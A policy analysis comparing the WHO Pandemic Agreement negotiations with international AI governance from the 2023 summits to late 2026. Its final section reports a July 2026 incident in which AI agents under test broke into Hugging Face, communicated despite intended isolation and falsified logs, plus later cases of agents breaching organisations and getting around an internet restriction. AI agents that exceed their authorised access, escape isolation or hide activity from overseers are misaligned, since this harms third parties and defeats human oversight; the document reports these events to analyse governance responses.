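When a new virus appears, laboratories in the affected country isolate it and read its genetic sequence. Companies elsewhere can use the sample, or just the sequence, to develop tests and vaccines. Rich countries, where most of these companies are, want the material quickly and with few conditions. Poorer countries want a guarantee that if they share a virus, they will not be among the last to get the vaccine, as many were in 2021.

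The dispute over virus samples and the vaccines made from them began before COVID-19. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories in 2007 because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, governments agreed on a framework for sharing influenza viruses, but it did not cover coronaviruses.

The Pandemic Agreement, as adopted (WHO, 2025), settles the principle that countries share pathogens and benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its production of vaccines, medicines and tests for the disease. It must donate at least 10 per cent of its production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. A company making 50 million doses a month would aim to supply 10 million through WHO, at least 5 million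 of them free.

The value of this depends on which manufacturers take part, and the annex still has to define "participating manufacturer". If companies with half of the world's production signed contracts, WHO could count on about 10 per cent of world supply.

The two sides also disagree about how to enforce the contracts. In July 2026 developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Open databases let scientists anywhere start work at once, which saves time in an outbreak. But if nobody records who downloaded a sequence, WHO cannot easily show that a company used it and owes something in return. In public the two sides describe the aim similarly. The EU's opening remarks in March, reproduced in EEAS's *Sixth meeting of the open-ended Intergovernmental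 Working Group* (2026), support both rapid sharing and "significantly improving equitable access".

By September delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and whom an advisory group would report to. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a calm round in which positions moved closer, and some delegations saw no reason to rush given the stakes. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally takes the side of developing countries, but the caution he reports makes sense, because access to pathogens is the best bargaining tool these countries have and a weak annex would give it away. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has told delegates that the real deadline is the next pandemic. Nobody knows when that will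 come, so each government can reasonably hope that the others will give in first.

### How the duties changed between drafts

The officers chairing the talks wrote the first full draft, known as the zero draft, and WHO circulated it in February 2023. Some of its duties can be compared with those that governments adopted two years later.

| Subject | Zero draft, 2023 | Agreement and resolution, 2025 |
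|---|---|---|
| Patents during a pandemic | Parties take measures to support temporary waivers of intellectual property rights | Parties cooperate, "as appropriate", on temporary measures they have agreed to in other organisations |
| Prices | Governments compel companies that received public money for production to disclose prices and contract terms | Governments "endeavour" to publish the terms of their own purchase contracts |
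| Injuries from vaccines | Parties set up a global compensation scheme by a date left blank | WHO's director-general develops non-binding advice on managing legal risks |
| Products for WHO | 20% of production, half donated and half at affordable prices | Target of 20%, at least half of it donated, with the details left to the annex |

The first three duties became much weaker. The zero draft would have required companies that took public money to reveal their prices, whereas the agreement only requires governments to try to publish the terms of their own purchases. The treaty no longer includes the compensation scheme.

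The 20 per cent share did better. Rigby and Tétrault-Farber (2023), in *Draft WHO pandemic deal pushes for equity to avoid COVID 'failure' repeat*, called it one of the draft's most concrete proposals. The agreement kept the figure but dropped protective equipment from the list of products. To help poorer countries, governments also required the annex to cover annual payments, which the zero draft did not mention among its options. These provisions will have no effect until governments finish the annex.

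The comparison probably exaggerates how much political momentum governments lost between 2023 and 2025, because they had never agreed to the zero draft. Jamie Love of KEI found it "surprisingly strong", and Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic treaty zero draft proposes WHO gets 20% of products* (2023) predicted that it would not survive in that form. Drafters often ask for more than they expect to get. But the duties in the Montreal Protocol became stronger over time.

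### The virus's origin, domestic politics and the American withdrawal

The Option Space suggests that an incident is more likely to lead to an agreement if the harm crosses borders, an international body with the right expertise already exists, the cause is clear, governments' interests are aligned, and solutions are ready. COVID-19 easily met the first two conditions, but its cause was in dispute and governments' interests diverged widely in the talks on pathogen sharing.

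Scientists still disagree about whether the virus passed naturally from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and China has not released all the data that investigators requested. The Soviet Union, by contrast, explained most of what had gone wrong at Chernobyl within four months. The zero draft of the agreement required states to apply international standards to laboratories that genetically alter organisms to make them more dangerous or infectious. This clause may have been dropped because of the dispute over the virus's origin, though governments could have had other reasons, such as not wanting to regulate their own research. The adopted agreement mentions laboratory safety more generally, as something that national prevention plans should cover if resources allow. The dispute probably did more damage by making some American politicians distrust WHO.

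The treaty had also become a domestic political issue by the time governments adopted it. Opponents in several countries claimed that WHO would be able to order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination. The agreement now states that nothing in it gives WHO authority to do either, or to make countries ban or accept travellers, but opposition has continued. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, quotes that clause but objects that Canada's cabinet could ratify without a vote in parliament. Canada's government says it will not decide whether to sign until the Assembly adopts the annex. The delay therefore gives opponents more time to organise before governments commit.

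President Trump announced the American withdrawal from WHO in January 2025 and told officials to stop negotiating the agreement. According to Rebel News, the United States says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The withdrawal cannot explain why negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline, when the United States was still taking part. It may have made adoption a little easier, since the United States had often defended its drug companies' patents in such talks. But WHO lost its largest government funder, and the country where several major vaccine makers are based will not be a party to the agreement. Poorer countries have less to gain from a system for sharing vaccines if those companies stay out.

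### The faster route through the health regulations

While the treaty talks dragged on, governments also amended the International Health Regulations. They made more than 300 proposals, dropped most of them over two years of talks, and came close to failure before adopting the rest on the last day of the 2024 Assembly. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* lists the main results as a new, higher alert level called a pandemic emergency, a principle of solidarity and equity, and a mechanism for coordinating funds.

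The Pandemic Agreement and the amendments to the International Health Regulations differed mainly in what happened after adoption. A state has to ratify the agreement to be bound by it, but the amendments bind every party that does not object in time. According to the British government's account (UK Parliament, 2025), WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, and they had until 19 July 2025 to reject them or enter a reservation. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025, 475 days after adoption. The Pandemic Agreement was not yet open for signature 542 days after its adoption.

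Under this opt-out procedure, a government that loses interest is bound unless it acts, whereas it would stay outside a treaty that needed ratification. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments go further, since parties cannot opt out of them.

The opt-out also makes refusal simple. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025), and Italy refused them the same week. The amendments entered into force for Canada on 19 May 2026, eight months later than for most states. The procedure works well for bringing in governments without a strong preference, but it cannot bind those determined to stay out.

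Negotiators might have used the same route for pathogen sharing. The zero draft noted that WHO could adopt all or part of the sharing system under Article 21 of its constitution, which covers regulations that bind states unless they opt out. The 2025 agreement instead made the system an annex to a treaty that each state must ratify. An opt-out would have shortened the wait after adoption, but governments would still have had to settle the dispute over contracts and anonymous access that is holding up the talks.

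### Adopting a text and deferring its hardest part

Governments adopted the agreement in 2025 without its annex on pathogen sharing because they could not agree on the terms. Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* (2025) describes the original timetable as ambitious from the start, given how much countries' interests differed. Health Policy Watch describes the design as deliberate. Deferring the annex let negotiators keep settled provisions from being reopened, and the remaining work was given a deadline and a group responsible for it.

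Deadlines had helped before. The Independent Panel's *It’s time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) points out that governments worked until the last hour to finish the health regulations in May 2024 and the agreement in May 2025. The panel hoped for the same in 2026, but governments agreed only to an extension. In 2024 and 2025, negotiators could finish on time by weakening or postponing a duty. That was harder to do with the annex because it contains what they had already postponed.

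The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the Convention on Nuclear Safety also deferred difficult issues, but with less risk, because both could take effect while governments negotiated what they had left out. The Pandemic Agreement's undisputed articles, on subjects such as disease surveillance and health workers, cannot take effect until governments agree on the disputed annex.

Governments probably linked the agreement to the annex to protect the bargain between rich and poorer countries. Many of the duties on prevention and surveillance would fall heavily on poorer countries, and rich countries want those duties in force. If the agreement could take effect without the annex, rich countries would have less reason to make concessions on vaccines. The agreement applies the same logic within the sharing system, whose parts must all start operating at the same time. Without the link, poorer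 countries might not have adopted the text at all.

The Assembly has urged states to follow the agreement voluntarily if another pandemic emergency begins before the annex is ready. Two provisions that governments moved into the amended health regulations have been in force for most states since September 2025: the definition of a pandemic emergency, which the agreement uses, and the mechanism for coordinating funds, which it relies on.

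## The AI summits from 2023 to mid-2026

The first international talks on frontier AI followed the release of a popular product and a series of expert warnings, rather than an accident. Governments held four summits in 27 months, and by the third the main subject was investment. The summits produced declarations, promises from companies and a network of testing institutes, but no binding limit on frontier AI.

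### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Within four months, 58 per cent of American adults had heard of it, according to polling cited in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). A prominent open letter called for a pause in training more powerful models, and by late May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive was warning of human extinction. The release also set off a rush to invest. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, and the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023. Unlike a reactor accident, ChatGPT therefore gave governments reasons to want the technology as well as to fear it.

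Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models through misuse or loss of control. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies that might differ, and meet again in 2024, but they set no limits and created no secretariat.

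A smaller group also discussed testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the EU, ten countries and ten company names. China is not among the countries, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four developers agreed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

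### More specific promises in Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which made innovation and inclusivity goals alongside safety. They also stated their intention to build an international network of safety institutes. In a more detailed statement the next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two severe risks: models that help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. The ministers planned to work out when such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints all three texts.

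China took part in the ministers' discussions but signed neither document, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* shows. The leaders' declaration included a commitment to "democratic values", which may have deterred Beijing, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the ministers' statement doesn't contain the phrase.

The firmest promise in Seoul came from sixteen companies, which each agreed to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, setting out which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. They also agreed that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The commitments were voluntary, and companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

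### Paris and New Delhi

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and invited about 100 countries. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by two AI risk specialists, reports that the organisers omitted the companies' progress on their Seoul promises from the programme. The organisers also moved the scientific report on AI risks, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, to a side event. France used the summit to announce $112 billion of investment.

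| Statement | Signed by the US | Signed by China | What governments promised on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | A shared scientific understanding of the risks |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Yes | No | Cooperation between safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes | No | Work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | Yes | No action on severe risks, according to its critics |

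China signed the Paris summit's statement, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. The United States and Britain refused, apparently for different reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, complained of "hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the statement was unclear on global governance and did too little on national security, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The British refusal is therefore poor evidence that the government had lost interest in severe risks, although some commentators have read it that way.

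India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Seven months earlier, in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, Fuelle and Lang (2025) had urged governments to use the summit to promote common tests for AI models. They argued mainly that businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust it. At Bletchley the case for testing had rested on the risk of catastrophic harm, so even supporters of testing had changed their argument to suit the new political mood.

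The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had moved the same way. Kraus found that its leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". At their June 2026 summit in Évian, the leaders discussed sharing information about incidents. But their texts left out the G7's system for voluntary reporting by AI developers, which had been updated only the month before, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

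### What became of the company commitments

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of the twenty as having published a framework by December 2025. Comparing that list with the Seoul text shows that ten of the twelve were original signatories and two joined later. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but neither had Mistral, which is based in France, the host of the summit that served as the deadline.

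The deadline probably helped, because it gave companies a date to meet even though the hosts of the Paris summit had lost interest in the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that more than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, although some came after the summit.

The frameworks were often weak. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight, but only six companies had both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. But a company that matched its best peer on every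 criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have done much better.

Some companies then retreated from the hardest part of the pledge. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Neither point casts much doubt on the finding about pauses, because Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments weakening without a clear justification.

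Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. Treaty negotiators face the same free-rider problem. A company cannot meet this condition by itself, and the summits created no way for governments to meet it.

The commitments led to some legal duties. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Developers can also use a framework to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies still write their own frameworks, but developers covered by these laws can no longer simply stop writing them.

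### The safety institutes

Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own in November 2023. Japan, Canada and South Korea followed with plans for their own. In autumn 2024 the United States announced an international network that also included Australia, France and the EU.

The two leading AI safety institutes changed their names within months of the Paris summit. Britain's became the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was also given the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That task makes it unlikely to propose international limits.

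Both still kept testing models. In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, adding to those it had made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. An executive order that June set up a separate voluntary scheme for government access to new models. The order gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the centre's evaluations will be part of the scheme.

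### The slower formal tracks

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limits on how capable a model may be. It needs only five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from the organisation's members, so no single country can block it. The United States was among the first to sign, after seeking exemptions for private companies, but the administration that signed it left office four months later.

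The United Nations moved more slowly than the summits, but it invited all 193 member states to its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments agreed in 2024 to create the dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, and the dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In written submissions before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Sending such a low-ranking official suggests that Washington was not ready to negotiate there.

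Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also led the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, is one of two chairs of the 40-member panel. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. In its first report, the panel estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be roughly three to six times as large by the dialogue's second session, in May 2027. The dialogue has no mandate to meet after that session, while the panel has a three-year mandate.

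### Why the subject changed

The hosts' aims best explain the change at the Paris summit. France was planning the summit before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. In late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models, although it had proposed such rules 18 months earlier. In the meantime, Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had co-founded Mistral, and he warned that the rules could kill the company. Because the summits had no secretariat, each host could largely choose the agenda. But France's aims do not explain the similar change at the G7 and NATO.

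Kraus considers the change of US government the main cause. That change does explain the American refusal to sign in Paris, three weeks after Trump took office, and the American institute's new tasks. Other governments also had reason to avoid a dispute with the new administration, which was threatening tariffs over foreign technology rules.

Competition with China is a less convincing separate cause because it was already intense when the earlier agreements were made. President Biden tightened controls on chip exports to China and still reached an understanding with President Xi on limiting AI in nuclear decisions. The rivalry did become more prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American investors.

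The absence of visible harm is harder to test as an explanation for governments' declining interest in safety. By mid-2026, lawsuits alleged that AI had caused or contributed to users' suicides, but this was not the kind of catastrophe that governments had warned of at Bletchley. The benefits were easy to see, and OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue by mid-2025. The lack of disasters probably made it easy for governments to turn their attention away from safety, while French and American politics determined when they did so. If that is right, interest in safety should have revived after AI agents attacked a company's systems in July 2026.

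### Lasting institutions or a substitute for agreement

Supporters of the summits can point to work that continued after the Paris summit. The institutes still test models, scientists have kept updating the report commissioned at Bletchley, and some company promises have become law. Activity outlasted public interest, as Peters and Hogwood found with American federal organisations.

Transformer takes the opposite view, arguing that polite declarations and non-binding commitments let governments appear to act while putting national interests first. The best evidence is the ministers' work on risk thresholds. In Seoul, they described the risks in some detail and set a date for proposals, but Transformer reports that the Paris summit ignored those promises entirely.

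The summits did not necessarily prevent a treaty. No major government was offering to accept binding limits on frontier AI in 2023, so without the Bletchley Declaration there would probably have been no joint statement with China. Ministers made a more avoidable mistake in Seoul, where they let their plan depend on the next host's goodwill. They could have told the institutes to draft the thresholds and report back, regardless of what France wanted to discuss.

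## The July 2026 attack by AI agents and what governments agreed afterwards

Interest in AI safety revived after July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. (An agent is a model that can carry out a series of actions by itself.) Within 78 days, the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel, and six American companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. In November, the American and Chinese presidents discussed keeping AI under human control. But by 3 December, none of these steps had put a binding limit on frontier AI.

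### The attack and the incidents that followed

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could attack computer systems. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

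Governments therefore knew within about six weeks who and what had caused the incident, whereas the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute after almost seven years.

More cases soon came to light. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. Late that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Because two leading developers were involved, it was hard to blame the problem on one careless company.

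The July attack was clearly salient, but it may not have been a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because the harm was hard for outsiders to see. Based on Birkland's findings on Three Mile Island, one would expect governments to respond weakly.

### What each step requires

The day numbers in this table count from 13 July, when the attack ended.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Whom it binds, and to what | Position on 3 December |
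|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 31 August (days 36 and 49) | OpenAI and Anthropic announce pauses in some training | Each company alone, for a few weeks | Carried out |
| 12 September (day 61) | Anthropic pledges to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promises the same | Each company alone | A pledge that either company can withdraw |
| 23 September (day 72) | Heads of Anthropic and OpenAI brief the UN Security Council | Nobody | Briefing held |
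| By 25 September (day 74) | OpenAI announces a wider pause | OpenAI alone, until it trusts its new safeguards | Announced without an end date |
| 25 September (day 74) | US-China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments, to meet again by November and to set up the channel | Presidents discussed AI in November; rules for the channel not public |
| 29 September (day 78) | White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily, to adopt internal controls and audits | First deadline is 31 December |
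| 10 November (day 120) | US treasury secretary's speech on AI and China | Nobody | Aims partly taken up in Shenzhen |
| 16 November (day 126) | US rule on remote access to advanced chips | Companies under US export law | Issued, with China opposed |
| 19 November (day 129) | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Neither government in writing | No published definitions or monitoring |
| 3 December (day 143) | US officials and the accord's signatories agree on dates | The same six companies, voluntarily | Deadlines on 31 December and 31 January 2027 |

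Of these steps, only the chip rule legally binds companies, and its purpose is to keep advanced computing power from China.

### Pauses and pledges by the companies

The companies were the first to respond in ways that disrupted their own work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

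After an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a category it defined broadly. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a new model because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

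Both companies paused when their own systems got out of control, which is surprising because the Future of Life Institute found that, by July, they had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally. However, each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and no rival had to pause too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to generalise this in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (distinct from the employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*). He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI matched that pledge. A company can keep it without the agreement of competitors, which it would need to coordinate the pace of development.

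Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Of these proposals, governments took up only the alerts, and only between two countries.

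### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026). The White House presented it alongside an executive order, and Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

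The companies agreed on dates 65 days later, when they met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place. Each will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review the company's compliance with the accord.

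The controls are meant partly to prevent models from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". This phrase fairly describes what happened in July, so the incidents' influence is easier to see in the accord than in most of the US-China talks.

Setting dates was an improvement, since a deadline had already helped get companies to publish the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. But each company will hire its own auditor, and a committee of its own board will judge its compliance. A company that falls short risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but nobody has the power under the accord to fine it. The accord also covers only American companies, so a Chinese developer could ignore its standards.

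### The dialogue and the incident channel

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. According to Roytburg, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Late on 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and create a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

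The announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Seven weeks later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). By contrast, the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents listed the facilities it covered and the information a government had to send.

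Specialists interviewed by VOA disagree about the threshold for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The July attack would meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack might well fall short of that threshold. A low threshold would give more warning of dangerous behaviour before anyone was hurt, but it would make each government reveal more about its companies' failures.

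Triolo adds that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, since a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. They would also need technical staff for the channel. He thinks the channel could stay useful during periods of tension if the two sides can protect sensitive information. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Accidents seem easier to start with, because a government can report one without admitting hostile intent.

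Bessent set out wider aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Exchanging test methods would be a useful next step because it would help each side judge the other's warnings without requiring either to limit development.

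Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in data centres abroad. Xi had come to Washington in September hoping for looser chip controls. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump three days after the rule came out. The AI talks can evidently survive a dispute over chips, at least while both leaders want good relations for other reasons.

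### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The broader version would cover a single drone strike, while the narrower one might allow a drone to choose its own targets once a commander had approved the operation.

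The Chinese account is more general. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Czech site Centrum.cz notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. No written statement after the talks included the military understanding (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

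The two accounts are compatible, since AI that always remains under human control could not start a military operation by itself. But only the American side has publicly described a military agreement. The Chinese account shows little movement between the two meetings, since Xi had used almost the same words in Washington eight weeks earlier. If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen understanding takes the principle of human control that President Biden and Xi accepted for nuclear weapons in November 2024 and extends it to other weapons. The two governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

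Trump gave a different account again on 20 November, when he told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race. Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them. Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions the exchange on testing that Bessent had expected, or a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents did discuss AI before the end of November, but this meets the September deadline only on a generous reading.

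### Whether the attack caused the US-China steps

The strongest evidence that the attack influenced the two governments is the subject of their first agreement. They agreed on a way to report AI incidents, 74 days after the most widely noticed one so far, although they could have begun with chips, military AI or biological weapons. Bessent made the American proposal while OpenAI and Anthropic were still disclosing new cases.

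The diplomatic calendar is another possible explanation for the timing. Ten days before the attack began, the South China Morning Post reported that China would host APEC in Shenzhen in November and that sources expected Trump and Xi to meet at the G20 summit in Miami a few weeks later (Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). The two presidents had also met in Beijing in May. They would have needed things to announce at these meetings even if the attack had not happened.

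The United States and China were also trying to protect a trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the May and September meetings, including bodies for trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and better communication on AI risks. An incident channel with no agreed triggers was easy to add to this list. The truce alone does not easily explain why Washington put effort into the channel, since the two sides had plenty of trade business to announce.

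American officials had also worried about AI and cyberattacks before July. In the spring, Anthropic's Mythos model showed it could carry out such attacks, and in June Trump signed the order on early access to new models. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* describes the officials who handled both. This concern could have led to the American proposal even without the Hugging Face attack. The influence of the earlier concern is hard to separate from that of the attack, which gave officials a vivid example of what they already feared.

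The planned summits best explain why the agreements came in September and November. The incidents probably help to explain why the September agreement was about incidents, much as the missile crisis finally prompted the creation of a hotline that people had proposed years before. That conclusion would be considerably weaker if an American draft of the channel from before July came to light. There is little reason to think the attack led to the military understanding in Shenzhen, which continues the Biden-Xi agreement and deals with a different danger.

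### Who opposed limits, and why

Trump was the most important opponent for most of this period. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. He has argued that limits would "stifle" a technology in which America leads. Bessent, who shares part of this view, told CNBC that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

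Companies were divided. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example supports the idea that a company can restrain itself, but that restraint does not help if a less cautious rival goes ahead.

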